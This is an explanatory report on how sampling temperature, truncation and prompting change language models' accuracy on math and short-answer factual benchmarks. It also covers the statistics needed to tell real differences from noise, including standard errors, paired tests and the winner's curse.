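# How sampling temperature and prompting change the accuracy of frontier language models on math and factual questions

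## How an answer is sampled, steered and graded

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. It computes how probable each possible next piece is given the text so far, adds one of them, and repeats until the answer is complete. Without retraining the model, users can change how it picks the next piece, usually through a number called the temperature. They can also change the prompt, meaning the instructions, examples and question that come before the answer. Many guides give advice on both, and they often recommend a low temperature for factual work, but Renze and Guven (2024) noted in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that such guides rarely cite evidence. This report covers how much each control changes the share of correct answers on math problems and short factual questions. The prompt now matters more for users of the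 newest models, because the leading providers stopped accepting a temperature setting on those models in 2025 and 2026.

### From scores to a drawn answer

The pieces of text are tokens: short words, parts of longer words, digits, punctuation marks. At each step the model produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

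Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the logits are unchanged. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so temperature scales the gaps between logits. Lowering it widens the gaps, which favours the likely tokens more, and raising it narrows them.

Suppose, for example, that a question has three possible answers, each one token long, and at T = 1 the model gives answer A a probability of 0.5, answer B 0.3 and answer C 0.2. The probabilities at another temperature are found by raising each of these numbers to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row of the table. At T = 2 the power is one half, so the calculation uses square roots.

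| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, where it would divide by zero. As T approaches zero, the share of answer A approaches one, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to always take the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it gives the same output every time.

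A higher temperature lowers accuracy if A is the right answer and raises it if B is. As the temperature rises, the chance of sampling A falls from 100% under greedy decoding to 66%, 50% and then 42%, while the chance of sampling B rises from zero to 24%, 30% and 32%. A remains more likely than B at every temperature.

A test contains both kinds of question, and its average can hide how temperature affects each. Suppose every question on a test has these three probabilities. If A is right on 60% of the questions and B on the rest, accuracy falls from 60% at temperature zero to 49%, 42% and 38%. If A is right on only 30% of them, accuracy goes from 30% to 36%, 36% and 35%. In the second case, accuracy barely changes across the temperatures above zero, although the chance of a correct answer changes on every question.

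Real questions seem to follow the same two patterns. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) ran a temperature sweep, repeating a test at several temperatures with everything else held fixed. They gave programming, math and multiple-choice problems to four models with publicly downloadable weights, typically drawing 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the chance of success either started at one and fell as the temperature rose, or started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell. Many of the easier questions in the second group peaked very close to zero temperature, perhaps because a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong first choice. The lowest temperature tested was 0.075, so the starting values of exactly one or zero were not observed but inferred from the argument that greedy decoding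 always gives the same answer.

When B is the right answer in the three-answer example, its share keeps rising slowly towards one third as the temperature increases, so accuracy does not fall. Accuracy falls at high temperatures in a real model because the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of them nonsense in any given place, and a high temperature moves probability to all of them.

Length makes this worse, because most answers take hundreds of draws. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, measured a median of 212 tokens per response on grade-school math problems and 398 on a harder multiple-choice test. If each draw had a 0.1% chance of producing a token that ruins the answer, 81% of responses of the shorter length and 67% of the longer would avoid such a token. At 1% per draw, the figures would be 12% and 2%. Models can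 sometimes recover from a bad token, so these estimates are too pessimistic, but they show why a small increase in unlikely tokens can matter a great deal.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but when an answer is longer than one token, this does not guarantee the most probable complete answer. For example, an opening word with probability 0.6 may lead to ten equally likely endings, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. Another opening word with probability 0.4 may lead to only one ending, so that complete answer has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses the first opening word and therefore misses the most probable answer.

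Truncation is a remedy for the nonsense tokens. It drops unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the rest:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p takes a set fraction of the top token's probability as a cutoff and drops every token below it.

A more recent method, top-n-sigma, keeps the tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest logit. In the three-answer example at T = 1, top-k with k = 2, top-p with p = 0.7 and min-p with a fraction of 0.5 all drop answer C, which leaves A at 0.625 and B at 0.375. (These settings are much stricter than usual. La Rosa used k = 40, p = 0.95 and a min-p fraction of 0.05, following earlier papers.) Applying temperature before the filter can change which tokens are kept. At a temperature of 2, answer C rises to 0.26, which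 is more than half of A's 0.42, so min-p keeps it. Top-k and top-n-sigma keep the same tokens in either order, because temperature rescales all logits by the same factor.

### Steering with the prompt

A prompt acts before temperature does. The model computes its logits from all the text that precedes the next token, so a new prompt changes the z values in the formula, while temperature only rescales them. A clearer question or a helpful example might therefore put answer B ahead of answer A, which no temperature can do. Prompt-based steering means changing a model's behaviour through a system prompt, instructions or examples, without editing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activations.

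The system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Renze and Guven wrote five system prompts for the same multiple-choice questions. The baseline asked only for the answer. Of the others, one told the model that it was an expert in the subject, one asked it to recite what it knew about the problem before answering, and one told it to think step by step. The fifth combined these three and added self-criticism.

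Prompts can also contain in-context examples, which are solved questions for the model to imitate. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several. Renze and Guven put one solved example in every prompt and adapted it to the prompt's instruction, so the step-by-step prompt came with a step-by-step solution. A difference in results between two of their prompts therefore reflects the combined effect of the instruction and the example.

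A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. It can help because each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, measured the effect on an early model with 6 billion weights. The model solved 20.6% of their grade-school problems when trained to write full solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer. They changed the training and not the prompt, but the comparison isolates the value of the written steps well.

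Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for one. Providers often offer a reasoning effort setting that controls how long the model reasons. In *AMO-Bench* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort averaged about 37,000 tokens per problem on the benchmark's olympiad-level questions and 6,000 to 7,000 on easier competition problems.

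With such models, it takes some care to tell a prompted chain of thought from a built-in one. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) used xAI's Grok-4.1, which let them switch built-in reasoning on and off. Their two prompts were identical except that one opened with "Solve this step by step." They tested both prompts with reasoning on and off, and ran each of these four conditions at four temperatures.

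### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from a few public tests, or benchmarks, which differ a lot in size. The last column of the table gives how many percentage points one question is worth on each.

| Test | Questions | Answer | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | a number | 0.08 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | a number or expression | 0.2 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | a whole number from 0 to 999 | 3.3 |
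| AMO-Bench | 50 | a number, set, expression or description | 2.0 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | a short fact | 0.02 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | a short fact | 0.1 |

On a single year of AIME, one problem can make the accuracy of two settings differ by more than three percentage points. The next section covers standard errors, which determine how large a gap must be to be meaningful.

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Most of the problems are for training, and the standard test portion has 1,319 (*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, 2026). MATH is harder and consists of 12,500 competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing. MATH-500 is a subset of those test problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, wanted more problems to train on, so they moved 4,500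 of the test problems into their training data and kept 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation. Other researchers have used those 500 since.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs two versions a year, each with 15 problems. Researchers often pool the 30 problems from 2024 with the 30 from 2025. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is almost never right.

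An and colleagues made AMO-Bench because existing contest questions were becoming too easy for top models. Its 50 problems are new, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data, and experts judged each one to be at least as difficult as the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team also tested candidate problems on several leading models, three attempts each, and kept a problem only if at least two of the models failed to solve it every time. When the test was released in October 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had the best score, 52.4%. Since responses vary, the team sampled 32 per problem and averaged their scores. That average is single-answer accuracy, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and most of the figures in the coming sections are single-answer accuracies.

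All four math tests are graded on the final answer alone. This makes grading easy, but as Cobbe et al. and Lightman et al. both pointed out, a response that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

The usual test for factual questions is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI released in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Paid writers composed its 4,326 questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Each has a single short answer that should not change over time. A second person answered each question independently, and the team dropped it if the two answers disagreed. Writers also had to replace a question unless at least one of four responses to it from OpenAI's models was wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are still flawed.

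Another language model does the grading on SimpleQA, with the reference answer in front of it. It assigns one of three grades:

- Correct means that the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- Incorrect means that the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- Not attempted means that the response does not fully give the reference answer but does not contradict it either, as with "I don't know".

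Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses themselves and disagreed with the grader on two.

The third grade matters because accuracy falls whenever a model declines to answer, or abstains. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and left 1% unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and left 35% unattempted, but it was right more often than GPT-4o on the questions it attempted (44.5% against 38%). So a prompt that makes a model more cautious can lower its accuracy without reducing what it knows. Whether that caution is rewarded depends on the scoring rule, which a later section covers.

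Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities alone. They removed near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources and questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers, then balanced the topics and discarded some of the easiest questions. They also changed the grading. Numeric answers now have an acceptable range, so a response of 8,333 to a question whose answer is 8,282 is now correct instead of incorrect. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted.

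Both sets are meant for closed-book use, where the model has no search tool and must rely on what it retained from training. Haas and colleagues found that scores become nearly perfect when models can use tools. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. When choosing among similar questions, the team preferred those that GPT-4o and two other models had all got wrong, and GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set, on a measure that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions.

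### Finding the answer in the response

A grading program first has to find the answer in a response that may run to several pages, a step called answer extraction, and then compare it with the reference. Extraction errors can look like a change in the model's ability.

Salah and Muneer ran 39 AMO-Bench problems and first graded the responses with a program, which put accuracy at 22–24%. When they checked all 624 responses by hand, accuracy came to 29–32%. The program had cut some formulas short and rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. Correcting these errors raised measured accuracy by at least seven points, more than the overall difference of 2.6 points between the best and worst temperatures in the corrected results.

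An and colleagues graded the same problems more carefully. A program grades the 39 whose answer is a number, set or expression. For formulas, it substitutes several values for the variables and checks that the results match, so it can accept a correct answer written in an unusual form. A language model grades each of the other 11 five times, and a vote decides the grade. In a manual check of 1,000 responses, this procedure was right 99.2% of the time.

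Formatting errors are a common cause of low scores. Renze and Guven found that Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, gave 39% of its answers in the wrong format and another 36% in the right format but with the wrong choice, leaving about 25% correct. If the badly formatted answers had been right as often as the others, the score would have been about 41%. A prompt that only fixed the format could therefore raise the score substantially, and a temperature that disturbed the format could lower it just as much.

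La Rosa's study recorded how its grading program found each answer. The program labelled a response strict if it contained the final-answer sentence that the prompt had asked for, flexible if the program had to fall back on the last number or the last letter in parentheses, and failed if it found neither. Incoherent text usually contains a number, so it counts as a wrong answer on GSM8K, but the same sort of text counts as no answer on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test. Still, the extraction rule need not distort a comparison. La Rosa regraded 185,600 responses with a more tolerant rule, which changed 598 grades and shifted no model's accuracy loss from temperature by more than one point.

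Length limits cause a related problem, because every run has a maximum number of tokens and a response that reaches it before stating an answer counts as wrong. Sometimes the model is repeating the same text in a loop, and sometimes it is reasoning sensibly and needs more tokens. In La Rosa's runs, the limit on MMLU-Pro was 1,024 tokens, and OLMo-3, one of the wordier models, reached it on 47% of responses at a moderate temperature of 0.7.

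*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) compares a small reasoning model before and after further training. Under ordinary grading, the trained version scored 1.0 to 5.5 points higher. When the experimenters forced both versions to answer at the length limit, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points, so much of the gain had come from finishing on time. The experiment concerned training, but a prompt that asks for brevity or a temperature that breaks up loops could raise a score in the same way. Finishing on time helps a user who needs an answer, but it doesn't mean the model is better at mathematics.

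### Why much of the evidence comes from small models

Frontier models, the most capable of their day, have little left to gain on the older math tests. GPT-4 had already reached 92% on GSM8K, and An and colleagues noted in October 2025 that some models were above 90% on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. A model that scores 96% on GSM8K can gain at most four points, and in practice less, because Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of the problems contain serious errors.

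This ceiling hides losses as well as gains. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.98 at T = 1, that probability is 0.996 at T = 0.7. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 therefore lowers it by less than two percentage points, whereas the same change lowers the probability of answer A in the earlier example from 0.57 to 0.50. A temperature sweep on questions that are easy for a model tends to show little change in accuracy, and is weak evidence of how the model would behave on hard ones.

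Researchers who want visible effects have therefore often used smaller open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, so anyone can run them at any temperature and draw as many responses as the budget allows. La Rosa collected 232,700 responses from thirteen such models, with 1.7 to 12 billion weights each. Orly and colleagues used models with 0.6 to 20 billion weights.

The results may not carry over to other settings. La Rosa ran the models with built-in reasoning switched off and used only 50 questions per test. La Rosa warns against applying the findings to reasoning mode, because a quick 25-question trial of one model with reasoning on showed a 10-point drop at high temperature that did not appear in the main runs. Small models can also score too low for a drop to show clearly. Mistral-7B scored about 30% on both tests, so it had little accuracy to lose, and its apparent steadiness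 is weak evidence that it tolerates higher temperatures.

Harder tests such as AMO-Bench avoid the ceiling, at least until models score near the top on them too, but they have few problems. Salah and Muneer sampled one response to each of 39 problems in each condition, so a single lucky or unlucky answer changed a score by 2.6 percentage points.

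## How large a difference must be before it is more than chance

A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly will not get exactly 18 right on every test of 30 questions. With a little luck either way it might get 15 or 21. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the value that endless testing would give. For an accuracy p on n questions, each answered once, it is:

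SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points on 30 questions, 2.2 on 500 and 1.5 on 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 60% on 30 questions is compatible with a true accuracy from about 42% to 78%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to report these standard errors next to their scores, because most reports just highlighted the highest number. Miller treats a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, and the true error can be much larger when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points without allowing for the grouping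 and 1.34 points after allowing for it. The 119 SimpleQA questions about Colombian municipalities may be related in the same way.

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests are too small for this to hold. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The method fails most plainly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 30 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that would put this model between 89% and 100%. The choice matters less for accuracies near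 50%. For a model that scores 60% on 30 questions, the Wilson interval is 42% to 75%.

### More runs or more questions

Asking the same questions several times removes some of the error. Let p_i be the model's chance of answering question i correctly, and let it answer every question K times. The standard error of the average score is then:

SE² = [Var(p_i) + mean(p_i(1 − p_i)) / K] / n

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. The second measures random variation in the model's answers to the same question, and it is the only term that shrinks with more runs. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three hypothetical 30-question tests on which the model's true average is 50%.

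| Test | 1 run | 4 runs | 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every p_i is 0.5 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Half the p_i are 0, half are 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| p_i spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

After a single run, the three cases look alike. In the first, the model has an even chance of getting each question right, and more runs average out the luck. In the second, the model gets the same 15 questions right every time, so more runs leave the standard error at 9.1 points, because another 30 questions from the same pool might have included 12 or 18 that the model can solve. In the third, Miller's example, four runs halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it.

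Whether the first term belongs in the error depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears and the second model's score has no error. But someone choosing a temperature for future work cares about questions that are not on the test, so their error calculation has to include the term.

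If new questions are free, it is best to spread a fixed number of answers over as many different questions as possible. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions and prompt wordings. But good new questions cost money. For programming tests, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates that repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 generated answers. An original olympiad problem surely costs far more than that, so collecting 32 responses per problem on AMO-Bench is sensible.

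### Lowering the temperature to shrink the error

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a test more precise (under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!"), even though greedy decoding should give the same answers on every run.

Miller's first example is a true/false test with one-token answers. At T = 1, the model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, as in the last row of the table, so Var(p_i) is 1/12. At T = 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1, every chance below it becomes 0, and Var(p_i) rises to 1/4. Lowering the temperature to 0 therefore removes the random variation in individual answers but triples the part of the variance that more runs cannot remove.

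In the second example, the score also changes. At T = 1, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so its average score is 67%. At T = 0, it correctly answers every question where that chance was above one half, which is 75% of the questions. Var(p_i) rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Switching to T = 0 therefore doesn't give a steadier measurement of the model's accuracy at T = 1, because the accuracy being measured is different.

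*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same trade-off in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, randomness in individual answers contributed more to the error than the choice of questions did at a temperature of 0.8, and less at 0.2. The total error was about the same at both temperatures.

Miller makes an exception for experiments meant to study the new temperature. For those experiments, Wang cautions about using average accuracy as the measure. Suppose a setting raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90% on every question. Someone who draws one answer gains a lot, but someone who draws many and takes the most frequent may gain nothing, because a majority vote would already be right almost every time at 60%.

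### Comparing two settings

If two settings were tested on different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two scores near 60% on 500 questions each, it is 3.1 points. Dividing the observed difference by its standard error gives a z-score. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the two settings were equally good. It is below 0.05, a threshold set by convention, when the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

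Temperature and prompt experiments nearly always put the same questions to every setting, which allows a paired comparison. A hard question lowers both scores, and subtracting the results question by question cancels much of that shared difficulty. If a_i and b_i are the two settings' chances on question i, and d_i is the difference between them, Miller's formula becomes:

SE² = [Var(d_i) + mean(a_i(1 − a_i)) / K + mean(b_i(1 − b_i)) / K] / n

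In a paired comparison, Var(d_i), the variation in how much the change of setting helps or hurts on each question, replaces the variation in difficulty. Var(d_i) is often small, so extra runs usually help a comparison more than they help a single score. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with typical pairs of models at about 50% accuracy. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8, and pairing with many averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

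Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who see only the published scores. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. On 500 questions at 60%, a gap of less than about 4.3 points is therefore probably within noise. The rule comes from pairs of different models, and two settings of one model may agree more closely than two different models do.

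When each setting answers each question once, McNemar's exact test compares their paired answers without a bell-curve approximation. It ignores the questions on which the settings agree. If the settings are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin flip. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 questions, on which a new method corrects 8 of the old method's errors and introduces 1 of its own. The probability that nine coin flips split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, in either direction, is 20/512, so the p-value is 0.039.

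If two settings disagree on five questions and all five favour the same setting, p is 2/32, or 0.063. With six, it is 0.031. Settings that disagree on fewer than six questions therefore cannot differ significantly by this test, however many questions the benchmark has. With ten disagreements, the split must be at least 9 to 1 to be significant. On *SudoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on 45 paired scenarios, a 9-to-1 split would be a difference of 18 percentage points.

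Even large tests often can't reliably distinguish models with similar scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons between small open-weight models on four public tests, including GSM8K. It checked whether each test had enough questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. This was true for all 23 gaps above 5 points but for none of the seven gaps of 2 points or less. Comparing the models' answers question by question, instead of comparing only their overall scores, reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

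### The best of several settings

The 0.05 threshold is meant for one comparison. If someone tests 20 new prompts that are all exactly as good as the old one, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The simplest correction for this multiple-comparisons problem, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons takes 2.11 times as many questions to detect the same gap.

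The winning score is also too high on average, because a setting is more likely to come first when it has been lucky. If several equally good settings differ only by independent luck, the best score exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two settings, 1.03 with four, 1.42 with eight and 1.77 with sixteen. (The relevant standard error here excludes whatever luck the settings share by facing the same questions.)

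Real differences between the settings reduce the overstatement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives its expected size as (1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is the multiplier just listed, and h² is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences. If half the variance is real, the expected overstatement is half of σ × κ. The formula assumes that earlier selection has not biased the old setting's score.

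Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for this effect in prompt tuning. They used two automatic search methods to find prompts for eleven open-weight models on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro. The best prompt's score on the same questions used to pick it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference. Some of the gap arises because the reference is the score of a weighted mix of the shortlisted prompts, which the best single prompt can really outperform. Still, the gap is large enough to change decisions. On the law questions with one search method, the best-prompt score and the reference agreed on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 15 of 44 cases.

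Leaderboards of different models have the same weakness. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that selecting the highest score inflated it by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 records set in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

To guard against chance differences, someone tuning a temperature or a prompt can choose the setting on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another. This leaves fewer questions for each step, which is a problem on a test that has only 30.

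### The Grok-4.1 experiment

Salah and Muneer's experiment on AMO-Bench suits these tools well because it varies temperature and prompt together on a strong model and reports all the counts. The table shows how many of the 39 problems the model solved in the 16 configurations, after hand grading. The reasoning-off column combines the two prompts, so its counts are out of 78.

| Temperature | Plain prompt, reasoning on | "Step by step" prompt, reasoning on | Both prompts, reasoning off |
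|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21/39 | 21/39 | 7/78 |
| 0.4 | 23/39 | 21/39 | 6/78 |
| 0.7 | 23/39 | 20/39 | 7/78 |
| 1.0 | 20/39 | 23/39 | 3/78 |

Salah and Muneer concluded that the plain prompt works best at moderate temperatures and the step-by-step prompt at the extremes. They advised users to default to the plain prompt at temperatures of 0.4 to 0.7, and suggested that telling a model to reason step by step interferes with its built-in reasoning. They reported no standard errors or significance tests.

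With the plain prompt, accuracy was 59.0% at T = 0.4 and 51.3% at T = 1.0. The unpaired standard error of this 7.7-point difference is 11.2 points, so the z-score is only 0.7. A paired test requires knowing which problems the model solved at each temperature, but the totals are enough to find the lowest possible p-value. It occurs if the model solved the same 20 problems at both temperatures and three more at T = 0.4. Three disagreements in the same direction give p = 2/8, or 0.25. Any other pairing consistent with the totals adds disagreements in both directions, which raises the p-value.

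The same limit applies to the gap between the two prompts at T = 0.7 (again 23 against 20) and to the reversed gap at T = 1.0. The claim that the prompts' ranking reverses rests on both gaps together, a swing of 15 points with an unpaired standard error of 16. Problem-level results might strengthen the evidence for that swing, but it is also the most striking pattern in a table with many possible comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction for all 120 pairs of the 16 configurations, a pair would need at least 13 disagreements, all in the same direction, to be significant under McNemar's test, which is a difference of 33 points.

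Chance alone could easily produce all the differences between counts in the reasoning-on part of the table. The eight counts there average 21.5 and have a standard deviation of 1.3. If neither temperature nor prompt had any effect, and the model's chances of solving the problems were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, repeated runs of a single setting would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 problems. The best of eight such runs would average about 25 correct, whereas the best actual count was 23.

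The study's most dramatic result is that built-in reasoning reportedly multiplied accuracy by 6 at T = 0 and by 14.3 at T = 1.0. With reasoning on, the model got 42 of 78 questions right at T = 0 and 43 at T = 1.0. With reasoning off, it got 7 and then 3, and that drop accounts for almost all of the growth in the multiplier. If ten correct answers fell at random between two equal conditions, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about a third of the time. One more correct answer with reasoning off at T = 1.0 would have reduced the multiplier from 14.3 to 10.8. The ordinary confidence interval also fails for such a small count, in the way Bowyer and colleagues describe. For 3 out of 78, it runs from slightly below zero to 8%.

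Changing the temperature also changed overall accuracy less than hand grading did. Built-in reasoning had an effect far beyond chance. Grok-4.1 got 172 of 312 answers right (55%) with reasoning on and 23 of 312 (7%) with it off. At T = 0 alone, the gap is about seven standard errors.

Temperature may still affect Grok-4.1's accuracy. An unpaired comparison of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 31 points, so a real effect of 5 or 10 points would probably have gone undetected.

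### Questions needed to detect a small gain

How many questions would settle a smaller difference? Miller's sample-size formula, in its simplest form, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the true difference to be detected, and V is the variance of the per-question difference between the two settings' results. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

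Suppose a new temperature raises accuracy from 60% to 62%. If each temperature is tested on a separate set of questions, V is the sum of the two variances, about 0.48, and the formula gives about 9,400 questions per temperature. If both are tested on the same questions, V is the share of questions answered correctly at only one temperature, minus δ². If 6% of questions are answered correctly only at the new temperature and 4% only at the old one, V is just under 0.1 and about 2,000 questions are enough.

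The next table uses the formula in reverse to show the smallest difference, in percentage points, that each test in this report would detect 80% of the time with one answer per question.

| Test | Questions | Standard error at 60% | Detectable, unpaired | Detectable, paired (10% disagreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 8.9 | 35 | none |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
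| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The AIME entry is "none" because 10% of 30 questions is three disagreements, too few for McNemar's test to reach significance. Only the full SimpleQA set could detect a two-point gain, and only with pairing. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a three-point difference that comes out at 969. (The example contains a slip. With the variances and correlation stated there, the formula gives about 730.)

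A disagreement rate of 10% is also optimistic for a model whose answers vary between runs. If its chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs at the same temperature disagree on a third of the questions. Detecting the two-point gain from single runs would then take about 6,500 questions, even with pairing. Ten runs per question at each setting would reduce this to about 650 if the temperature change raised accuracy equally on every question. If it raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, Var(d_i) would be above zero and the test would need more questions.

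## Why the same model scores differently from run to run

A model's score on the same test often changes between runs, even with the same prompt and settings. When the temperature is above zero, most of the change comes from randomly sampling tokens. Greedy decoding doesn't sample randomly, but scores can still change because of rounding errors, which depend on the number format, the hardware and how many other requests the server is handling. Different evaluation programs can also give different scores because they format prompts and extract answers differently.

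### Random seeds

A program that samples tokens starts from a seed, a number that determines the random numbers it will use. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed. They set the temperature to 0.8 and tested the models on the 2024 AIME, MATH-500 and 40 questions from the 2023 AMC, an easier contest than the AIME.

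They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but the upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds, because the standard deviation on a 30-question test would be only 9.1 points even if every question were a coin flip. In their later tests with ten seeds, the standard deviation was mostly between 3 and 8 points on AIME 2024 and below 2 on MATH-500. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports similar figures from eight runs per test, with a standard deviation below 5 points on AIME.

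One of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a single run could easily have scored 24% or 34%. Several teams had trained this model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and reported higher scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the resulting models on the same hardware and software, with ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for MATH-500. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the original model and four of the models trained from it.

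| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
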